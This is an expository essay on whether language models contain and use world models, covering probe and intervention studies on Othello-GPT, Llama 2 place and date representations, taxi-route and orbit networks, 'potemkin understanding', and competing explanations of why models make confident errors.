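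The definition requires a system to represent a domain and to use the representation. If a probe can read the state of the domain from a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the model represents the domain. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the comparison with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams, even though a trained classifier could recover the jet streams from its calculations. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it, as they did with the entity directions in Gemma. If they changed the representation of the fridge door from open to shut, a model that uses it should stop predicting sour milk.

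The definition leaves out a further requirement, which is knowing where the model fails. Kelvin's machine calculates a tide height for any date, but it cannot detect that a storm has pushed the sea a metre higher.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, on model-based accounts, a system without satisfactory internal representations and world models may lack understanding. Other accounts have different requirements and differ on what evidence could settle the matter.

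| Account | Representing and using a domain | Knowing where it fails | Evidence for understanding | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Use required, and in one version a representation too | Not required | Right inferences when a factor changes in an unfamiliar way | Correct explanations that break down when a factor changes |
| Chinese room | Not enough if a program does both | Not enough | Causal powers equivalent to the brain's | The system has nothing but a program |
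| Octopus | Both, with words linked to things outside language | Not required | Picking out the right objects and intents in a new situation | Replies that fit past conversations but not the situation |
| Causal mental models | Both | Partly, through a model of one's own internal state | Success that survives the removal of shortcuts | A fall to chance without them |
| Levels in mechanisms | Both | Not required, but important for trust | Outputs that change to match an altered representation | Success that depends on memorised answers |

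No test of a program's answers could persuade Searle that it understands, and neither could finding a world model inside it, because he could carry out that part of the program by hand too. Evidence could more easily weaken Bender and Koller's claim that form carries too little signal. It would count against the claim if a system trained on text alone kept passing tests that required it to connect words to things.

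Having a good model and knowing where it fails are separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. The unknown-entity direction in Gemma marks a name as unfamiliar without representing anything else about the person. Newton's theory, Mitchell and Krakauer's example of a concise causal account, was accurate enough for the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to predict the position of Neptune. In 1859 he used it again to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing an undiscovered planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which did not exist. Newton's equations become slightly inaccurate so near the Sun, but nothing in them indicated this.

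## Do language models contain models of the world?

Researchers have found a representation of the board inside a small network trained on a board game. When they changed that representation, the network's moves changed to match. Other networks, trained on taxi routes or planetary orbits, make almost perfect predictions but fail tests that a coherent model of streets or gravity would pass.

### A board learned from lists of moves

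In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one square, such as C5. The training data contained no rules or picture of the board, and didn't state which squares were next to each other, such as C4 and C5.

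On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong when reading the network's best layer. A probe that complex might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves. But the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong when fitted to an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

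Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single direction in the activations represents black throughout a game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified 99.6% of the squares.

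### Changing the board

A probe can recover a board from the network's activations even if the network does not use that board to predict moves, so the researchers also tested whether it does. They kept the list of moves the same, altered the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square, and checked which moves the network then predicted. If the network did not use the board, its predictions would not change to match the altered board.

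Li and colleagues did this in 2,000 unfinished games. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones included and the legal ones left out. In half of the games, legal play could produce the altered board. Measured against that board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. In the other half, no legal sequence of moves could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those impossible boards are the best evidence for a world model, because the network cannot have memorised the legal moves for a position that never occurs.

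Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simple addition:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per game, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The network's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Altering the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts. Network size also matters, because shallow networks in a follow-up study failed to use their representation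 of the board to choose moves (described in Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, represent the locations of real places. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name.

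The probe's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train it. The figure was 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City, many of them obscure schools, churches and public buildings. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the geography might be in the probe instead of the model. If the model only recorded which country each place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and look fairly accurate. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probes' training data. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, the average error for the missing countries was 0.164, compared with 0.071 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same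 country. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the dates it represents internally. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates. They set this neuron to a range of values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written, which changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. Three examples are much weaker evidence than 2,000 Othello games, and the test did not cover places. A list of coordinates also doesn't describe how the world changes, so they call their findings ingredients of a world model, not a causal model in their own right.

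### A false map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave the two points, then a series of directions, such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

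All three networks could give directions for journeys that were not in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Their next turn was legal almost every time, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

However, making legal next moves is weak evidence that a language model has a map of the board. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a long sequence of moves would reveal that it doesn't track the board.

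Vafa and colleagues based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of formal languages. Two situations are the same, in the theorem's sense, if exactly the same continuations are possible from both. This gives two requirements:

- **Treating equivalent situations alike.** If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same further directions after both.
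- **Separating different situations.** For two different situations, there are sequences of turns that are possible from one but not from the other. The network should find these differences and should not invent others.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Equivalent situations treated alike | Differences found that are real | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
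| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The scores depend partly on a cut-off. A sequence counts as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a turn at 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a difference. Shortest routes also contain no detours, so a network trained on them can be expected to give roundabout turns a low probability, even where the street exists. These points may explain some of the low scores in the first two rows. The network trained on random walks did have detours in its training data, yet it still passed the test of equivalent situations only half the time.

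To see what map the third network might be using, the researchers reconstructed one from its directions, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The map still contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. The researchers also introduced random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network's errors therefore can't be explained only as random mistakes by a system with a good map.

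The false map caused errors when a driver had to leave the planned route. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and about 67% of routes that long would have no replacements (0.99⁴⁰). A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid. The network trained on random walks still gave valid directions 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, even though its map was incoherent.

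The researchers also applied their tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well. The one trained on at most about 140,000 human championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. Expert players choose from a narrow range of moves, just as shortest routes use a narrow range of turns. Training data that covers more of the possible situations appears to produce a better model, although the random data sets in both studies were also much larger.

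### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

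They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by way of gravity, a few examples should have been enough. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

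In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula for the network's predicted forces was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program found a different formula for each of four other samples, and none was Newton's. It found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

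The comparison system had an easier task. Under Newton's laws, the path of a light planet hardly depends on its mass, so a network given only positions may have little evidence about m₁. But this can't explain the whole failure, because a network that had learned the law of gravity but not the planet's mass should still predict a force that falls with the square of the distance. The five formulas are better evidence that no simple law fits the predictions than that the network contains five different laws. The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and makes it the central question.

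Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small sample of labelled games, and had it label other games. A network that uses the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A network with no training before the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the earlier training on Othello had not helped.

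The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a different type of network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which measured only legal moves. A network can use a representation of the board for the task it was trained on but fail to use it for another.

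### What a capable agent must have learned

The taxi and orbit networks each had one narrow task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
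- An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, which doesn't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. The robot meets its goal if it turns left first and the door then opens at most k times in 50 pushes, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than k times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A perfect agent turns right when k is small and switches to left at k = 35, and 35/50 is 70%, the probability that the door opens. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment without the need to look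 inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the error in the estimated probability p̂ has a limit:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The 50 pushes require a goal of 101 steps, one for the first turn and two for each push and its result. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the estimate for the door is within 7 percentage points of the truth. Longer goals or fewer failures reduce the error.

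For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. If the door jams once in 1,000 pushes, the same formula allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be good at reaching its goals and badly wrong about how often something rare happens. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without containing any information about the probabilities.

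In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to reach longer goals. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but a low average failure rate was enough to recover the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random among actions. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half and the estimates are less accurate.

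The theorem does not conflict with the taxi study. A network that usually fails after one forced detour lacks the broad competence that the theorem assumes, so the theorem does not require it to contain a good map. To apply the result to a chatbot, one would have to show that its failure rate stays below some limit across a suitable set of long goals, in a world that changes. Richens and colleagues also stress that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The Othello interventions do provide evidence that a network uses its model.

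### From small networks to large language models

Researchers have repeated some of these tests on general-purpose language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports results from seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, trained on Othello. All seven reportedly learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that did not use labelled examples, and represented the board in similar ways.

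In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues applied their test of equivalent situations to eight chatbots, using puzzles about the seating of three people with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements settled the whole arrangement. When two different sets of statements leave the same arrangements possible, a chatbot should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 scored 21% on this test, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%. As with the taxi networks, a model could do well on the main task and still treat equivalent situations inconsistently.

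The probes for places and dates used Llama 2, from 2023, and the newest systems in the next study date from early 2025. The systems of 2026 are much more capable, so the earlier models' failure rates may not apply to them.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not fit the scheme and, when asked, recognised that the word did not rhyme. The researchers named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

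Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. If models can have potemkin understanding, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of them.

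The main experiment used a definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had correctly defined.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
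| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that coin-flipping would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 27% of the examples, not 55%. That is still a lot of errors about concepts they had just defined correctly.

The most serious objection to using a definition as the keystone is that people can memorise definitions, so a correct one may not show understanding in a person either. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but has yet to use it. They therefore tried keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement on further questions. Their standard was strict, though, because a model had to get ten more questions right. A model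 that was right 90% of the time would do that in only about 35% of attempts, if its errors were independent.

The researchers also don't report, for comparison with their main results, how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misapply it. They give examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the psychological examples came from Reddit posts, and experts decided which biases the posts showed, which is less clear-cut than deciding whether two words rhyme.

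In a second, automated method, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The potemkin rate was 0.62, which is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the figure includes cases where the answer was right and only the grade was wrong. In their example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagrees with its own answer. This inconsistency need not mean that the model has the wrong concept of a cousin, since it may only have made a mistake in grading.

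The researchers measured inconsistency separately by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later classify it. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet under the automated method, the potemkin rates of those two models were 0.66 and 0.50, both higher than GPT-4o's 0.46. DeepSeek-R1 also got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. A model can therefore classify its own examples consistently and still often fail to apply the concept when the task changes.

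## Do confident errors share a common cause?

All confident errors might come from lacking a proper model of the world. One reason to suspect this is that networks trained on taxi routes can give good directions from an incoherent map. This is one of four general explanations, and each leads to a prediction that we can test against known cases.

- The system lacks some information but has to answer anyway. The error should then disappear once the system gets the information or is free to decline.
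- The system extrapolates, applying what it has learned to inputs unlike its training data. Errors should then cluster on unfamiliar inputs, and training on such inputs should remove them.
- Training or grading doesn't penalise overconfidence. A proper score should then lower the system's confidence to match its accuracy, even where its answers stay wrong.
- The system has no world model. A system with a good model of the domain should then not make the error.

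The table gives the likely effect of each remedy in four cases of failure. It includes weather ensembles for contrast, since their probabilities are already well calibrated.

| Case | More data | Option to abstain | Proper score | Better model of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure birthday | Helps only if someone recorded the date | Works if the model uses it | Removes the confidence but not the error | No help |
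| Ds in DEEPSEEK | Probably unnecessary | Avoids the error but withholds an easy answer | Removes the confidence but not the error | Removes the error |
| Image far from the training data | Helps with the kinds of image added | Needs a signal of unfamiliarity | Little help if training images are all familiar | Helps in part |
| First Epic sepsis model | Helps if labels are clinical and patients local | Little help | Corrects the probabilities but misses the same patients | Helps in part |
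| Weather ensemble | Already plentiful | Unnecessary | ECMWF's AI ensemble already trains on one | Narrows the forecast but cannot remove chaos |

Missing information explains the birthday error best. But the prompt gave DeepSeek-V3 the option to decline, so the pressure to give a date must have come from its training. Missing information does not explain the letter-counting errors, because the prompt contains the whole word. Allowing the sepsis model to abstain would hardly have helped, because many of the patients it missed had low scores, just as healthy patients do.

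Newer models also sometimes fail to abstain when they have the option. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about simulated worlds, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of the terminal questions wrong when the right answer was "cannot determine". A system has to notice that information is missing before it can decline to answer for that reason.

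Extrapolation fits the errors on strange images, and it explains part of the sepsis model's trouble in hospitals with different patients. It fits the birthday error less well, because questions about birthdays are familiar and training on a million other people's birthdays would not help a model answer this one. With images, there is usually some pattern that a model can learn from more examples.

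The lack of a penalty explains why assistants guess on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". It does not explain the image classifiers, which developers train on the logarithmic score, a proper score. The training loss is an average over the N training examples:

L = (1/N) Σ S(c(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here S is the penalty for giving confidence c(xᵢ) when the outcome is zᵢ. An input unlike any xᵢ has no term in this sum, so the network's confidence on it comes from parameters fitted to other inputs and could be 30% or 99.99% without changing the loss. A proper score therefore rewards accurate confidence only on the kinds of input included in the sum.

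### The case for a missing world model

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends the fourth explanation in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities. He writes that a language model has only bits of text that it "stochastically reconstructs," and that this is why language models "hallucinate, frequently."

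In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus describes an AI-written biography that called the American comedian Harry Shearer British, although his Wikipedia article and many others say he was born in Los Angeles. Marcus suggests that the error arose because words for entertainers often appear near "British". He also describes a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that paired real authors with invented books, and a chess game in which ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move.

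The Shearer error is a better example for Marcus than the birthday would be, because the system got it wrong even though the information was available. Nobody could work out an arbitrary birthday from a model of how the world works. Someone could understand all of physics, biology and human behaviour and still not know that Adam Kalai was born in autumn.

Marcus can reply that his definition is broader than this, since he counts a database of people and their addresses as a world model. A database would fix the Shearer error. It would also help with a birthday that nobody recorded, but only because a search for it would return no result. That check for missing information would prevent the error, and the "world model" would contribute nothing about the date. In the essay on Shearer, Marcus himself lists the lack of a database and the lack of a world model as separate faults.

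Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thinks that language models lack world models, but he means something different by the term. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he describes world models as "mental models of how the world works" that systems should learn from sensory input. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation, he uses the term in the engineers' sense, for something that predicts the result of an imagined action. He wants such a model to leave out details that it can't predict, such as the motion of each molecule in a gas. A person's birthday is unpredictable in much the same way, so a world model of this kind would probably leave it out too.

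LeCun's account of hallucination rests mainly on other causes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that every token carries some risk of leaving the set of reasonable answers. If each of n tokens has the same independent risk e, the chance that the whole answer stays reasonable is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token carries an independent 0.1% risk of error, the chance of an error-free answer is 90% after 100 tokens and 37% after 1,000. LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption", and results on letter counting are evidence against it. By this formula, DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning should have made it less reliable than DeepSeek-V3, which printed a single number. Kalai and colleagues report that R1 was more reliable, because its early steps made the later ones easier. Image classifiers, which produce no sequence of tokens, also make confident errors.

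LeCun's other cause is extrapolation. Developers can train a model on the questions that most people ask, but it may answer with nonsense when given one from the long tail of questions unlike any of these. In the later conversation, he treats this as a separate limitation from the lack of a world model. He also says that future systems should be capable of "predicting the reliability of a prediction". This implies that a world model would not by itself tell a system when to doubt its predictions.

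The errors can also be unified by definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that users can observe in the output. To judge an answer, a tester specifies a reference world, which part of it the model has access to, and how to settle conflicts between sources. The reference world can be a simulator, a database or a single document. Suppose a document says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the document, but not if it is the real world.

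Defining hallucination as an inaccurate world model helps researchers compare tests that use the word in different senses. But if a database counts as the reference world, a wrong birthday is an inaccurate world model by definition, whatever produced it. The definition describes what false answers have in common but doesn't explain why a system gives them. It also covers error more than confidence, since it depends on whether a claim is false in the reference world, not on how sure the model was.

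### World models that hallucinate

If a missing world model caused confident errors, systems built around a world model should avoid them. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained such a system, a network with 350 million parameters, to predict the effect of each action, using video from 200 simulated tasks that included games and robot control. Its predictions often looked convincing but differed from what the simulator would have done.

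The network failed in three ways. It sometimes got the starting scene wrong, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of one from its training data. It sometimes ignored the action and predicted a plausible future that would have followed from almost any move. In Pong, it could predict that the ball would jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang attribute all three to thin coverage in the training data, which supports the extrapolation account. They also found signals of error that need no labelled examples. One is how much the predictions vary when the network starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 sequences that the network had not trained on, the signals rose with the error. They then used the signals to choose which situations to explore, and adapted the network to new environments with as few as 50 recorded runs. Thinly covered situations may also be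 harder in themselves, so the link between coverage and error does not prove that coverage is the only cause.

*MEND* (2026) handles such errors with a detector, separate from the world model, that scores each predicted state and finds suspicious regions. The system can then correct those regions or save the prediction for further training. Similarly, weather forecasters need an ensemble because a single run of a physics-based model doesn't show how uncertain its forecast is.

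*HalluWorld* tests more directly whether a single weakness causes many errors. If it does, a model that is good at one kind of question should tend to be good at it in every setting. The table gives GPT-5.5's error rates in two of the settings.

| Kind of question | Simulated grid worlds | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What caused an event, or what will happen next | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| Whether the evidence is sufficient to answer | 0.1% | 23.1% |

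The two weaknesses were reversed between the grid worlds and the terminal tasks. In the grid worlds, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about what it could see from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate on questions about causes from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that different hallucinations come from different kinds of failure. The comparison between settings is rough, because they wrote the questions in different ways and kept only the harder ones for the terminal tasks. Still, a single general deficit would be hard to reconcile with such a large reversal.

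The chess results also weaken Marcus's claim that language models never form a proper model of the board. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of the questions about chess positions wrong, compared with 48.3% without it. Some questions required the model to follow a long series of moves without being shown the board. Claude Opus 4.6 still got 24.7% wrong with reasoning, so the ability varies greatly between models.

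### People who understand and are still overconfident

Almost everyone agrees that people have world models, and people make confident errors too. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise typical results from experiments in which people answered questions and gave the probability that they were right. Answers given with 70% confidence were right about 60% of the time, and those given with 90% confidence were right about 75% of the time. When people were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they trusted their certainty enough to bet money on it.

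Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked in 1977 whether people who know more also know more about the limits of their knowledge. They found the hard-easy effect described earlier. People were best calibrated when they got about 80% of the questions right.

Critics objected that the choice of questions could produce this pattern. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues drew questions about German cities at random, and the overconfidence disappeared. Joshua Klayman and colleagues found in 1999 that people were only slightly overconfident when choosing between two answers, but very overconfident when giving a range that should contain the right number. Measured overconfidence therefore depends on the test, for people as well as language models.

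General-knowledge questions mostly test memory, so they are weak evidence about understanding. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as nonexperts were. Both groups' confidence also had similarly low resolution in Murphy's sense, meaning it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

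A defender of the world-model explanation could say that these experts' models were not good enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that people's world models are themselves messy patterns of thought that approximate a formal model when they work well. If so, having a world model is a matter of degree, and the defender needs to specify how good a model must be to prevent confident errors. Otherwise any error could count as evidence that the model was too poor.

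### Shortcuts and underspecified training

Two broader accounts of machine learning might cover several of these cases. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describe shortcuts as rules that work on standard tests but fail when conditions change. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. BERT's reliance on words such as "not" was such a shortcut.

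Shortcut learning explains why a network makes an error better than it explains why the network is confident. If a cue was nearly always right in training, the network learns to give high confidence wherever that cue appears. This explains why it confidently reports a starfish in a picture that has the colours of a starfish but no starfish, but not why its confidence stays high when everything else about the image is strange. Shortcut learning also doesn't fit the birthday example, which involves no misleading cue that would have given the right answer for other people.

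Alexander D'Amour and colleagues note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that training data rarely determines a single solution. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on a standard test but behave differently in use, even when only the random starting point changes.

Underspecification comes closer to explaining the confidence. If the data leaves a question open, a single trained model may still give a definite answer, and its user can't see that an equally good model would have answered differently. Deep ensembles make such disagreement visible. The birthday is an extreme case, since the training data is compatible with every date. But a single language model can represent that uncertainty in its token probabilities, which the user normally doesn't see. Underspecification also can't explain a misconception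 that the training text repeats often, because every model trained on that text would probably learn it.

### Why errors go unsignalled

A confident error requires both a wrong answer and the absence of a warning, such as a hedge or a low stated probability:

Pr(confident error) = Pr(error) × Pr(no warning, given an error)

Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and gives no warning on 150 of those. Its error rate is 20%, and 75% of its errors come without a warning, so 15% of its answers are confident errors. More data or a better model of the domain mainly reduces the error rate, while a proper scoring rule or an option to abstain mainly reduces the share of errors without a warning. A warning on every answer would bring that share to zero but help nobody, so testers also need to count the warnings on right answers.

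The five cases in the table provide little evidence that confident errors share a cause. DeepSeek-V3 lacked a fact in one test and a suitable procedure in the other. The image classifier had to choose among classes when none was right, and the first sepsis model had learned to predict billing codes. Each remedy that works in one case does little in at least one other. Of the four explanations, extrapolation covers the most cases, but only if it includes those with no pattern to extend.

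A shared explanation for why these errors come without warning is more plausible. In most of these cases, nobody had trained or corrected the system's confidence using outcomes from the kind of case it failed on. Weather forecasters, by contrast, compare their confidence with outcomes every day. If so, feedback should improve calibration on similar cases and help less on others. Consistent with this, Damani and colleagues' training improved calibration more on its own task than on other questions, and temperature scaling works on clear images but fails on distorted ones.

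Even this shared reason covers different mechanisms. Gemma's activations marked unfamiliar names, but its answers still described them as familiar, so feedback could train it to use a signal it already has. A ReLU classifier has no measure of distance from its training data, so developers would have to add one. For the sepsis model, feedback could make a low score accurately reflect the remaining risk, but could not identify which low-scoring patients were ill. The evidence is weakest for letter counting, because Kalai and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V3's answers but not its token probabilities. Those answers varied from trial to trial, so repeating the question would have shown that they were unreliable, which no single answer did.
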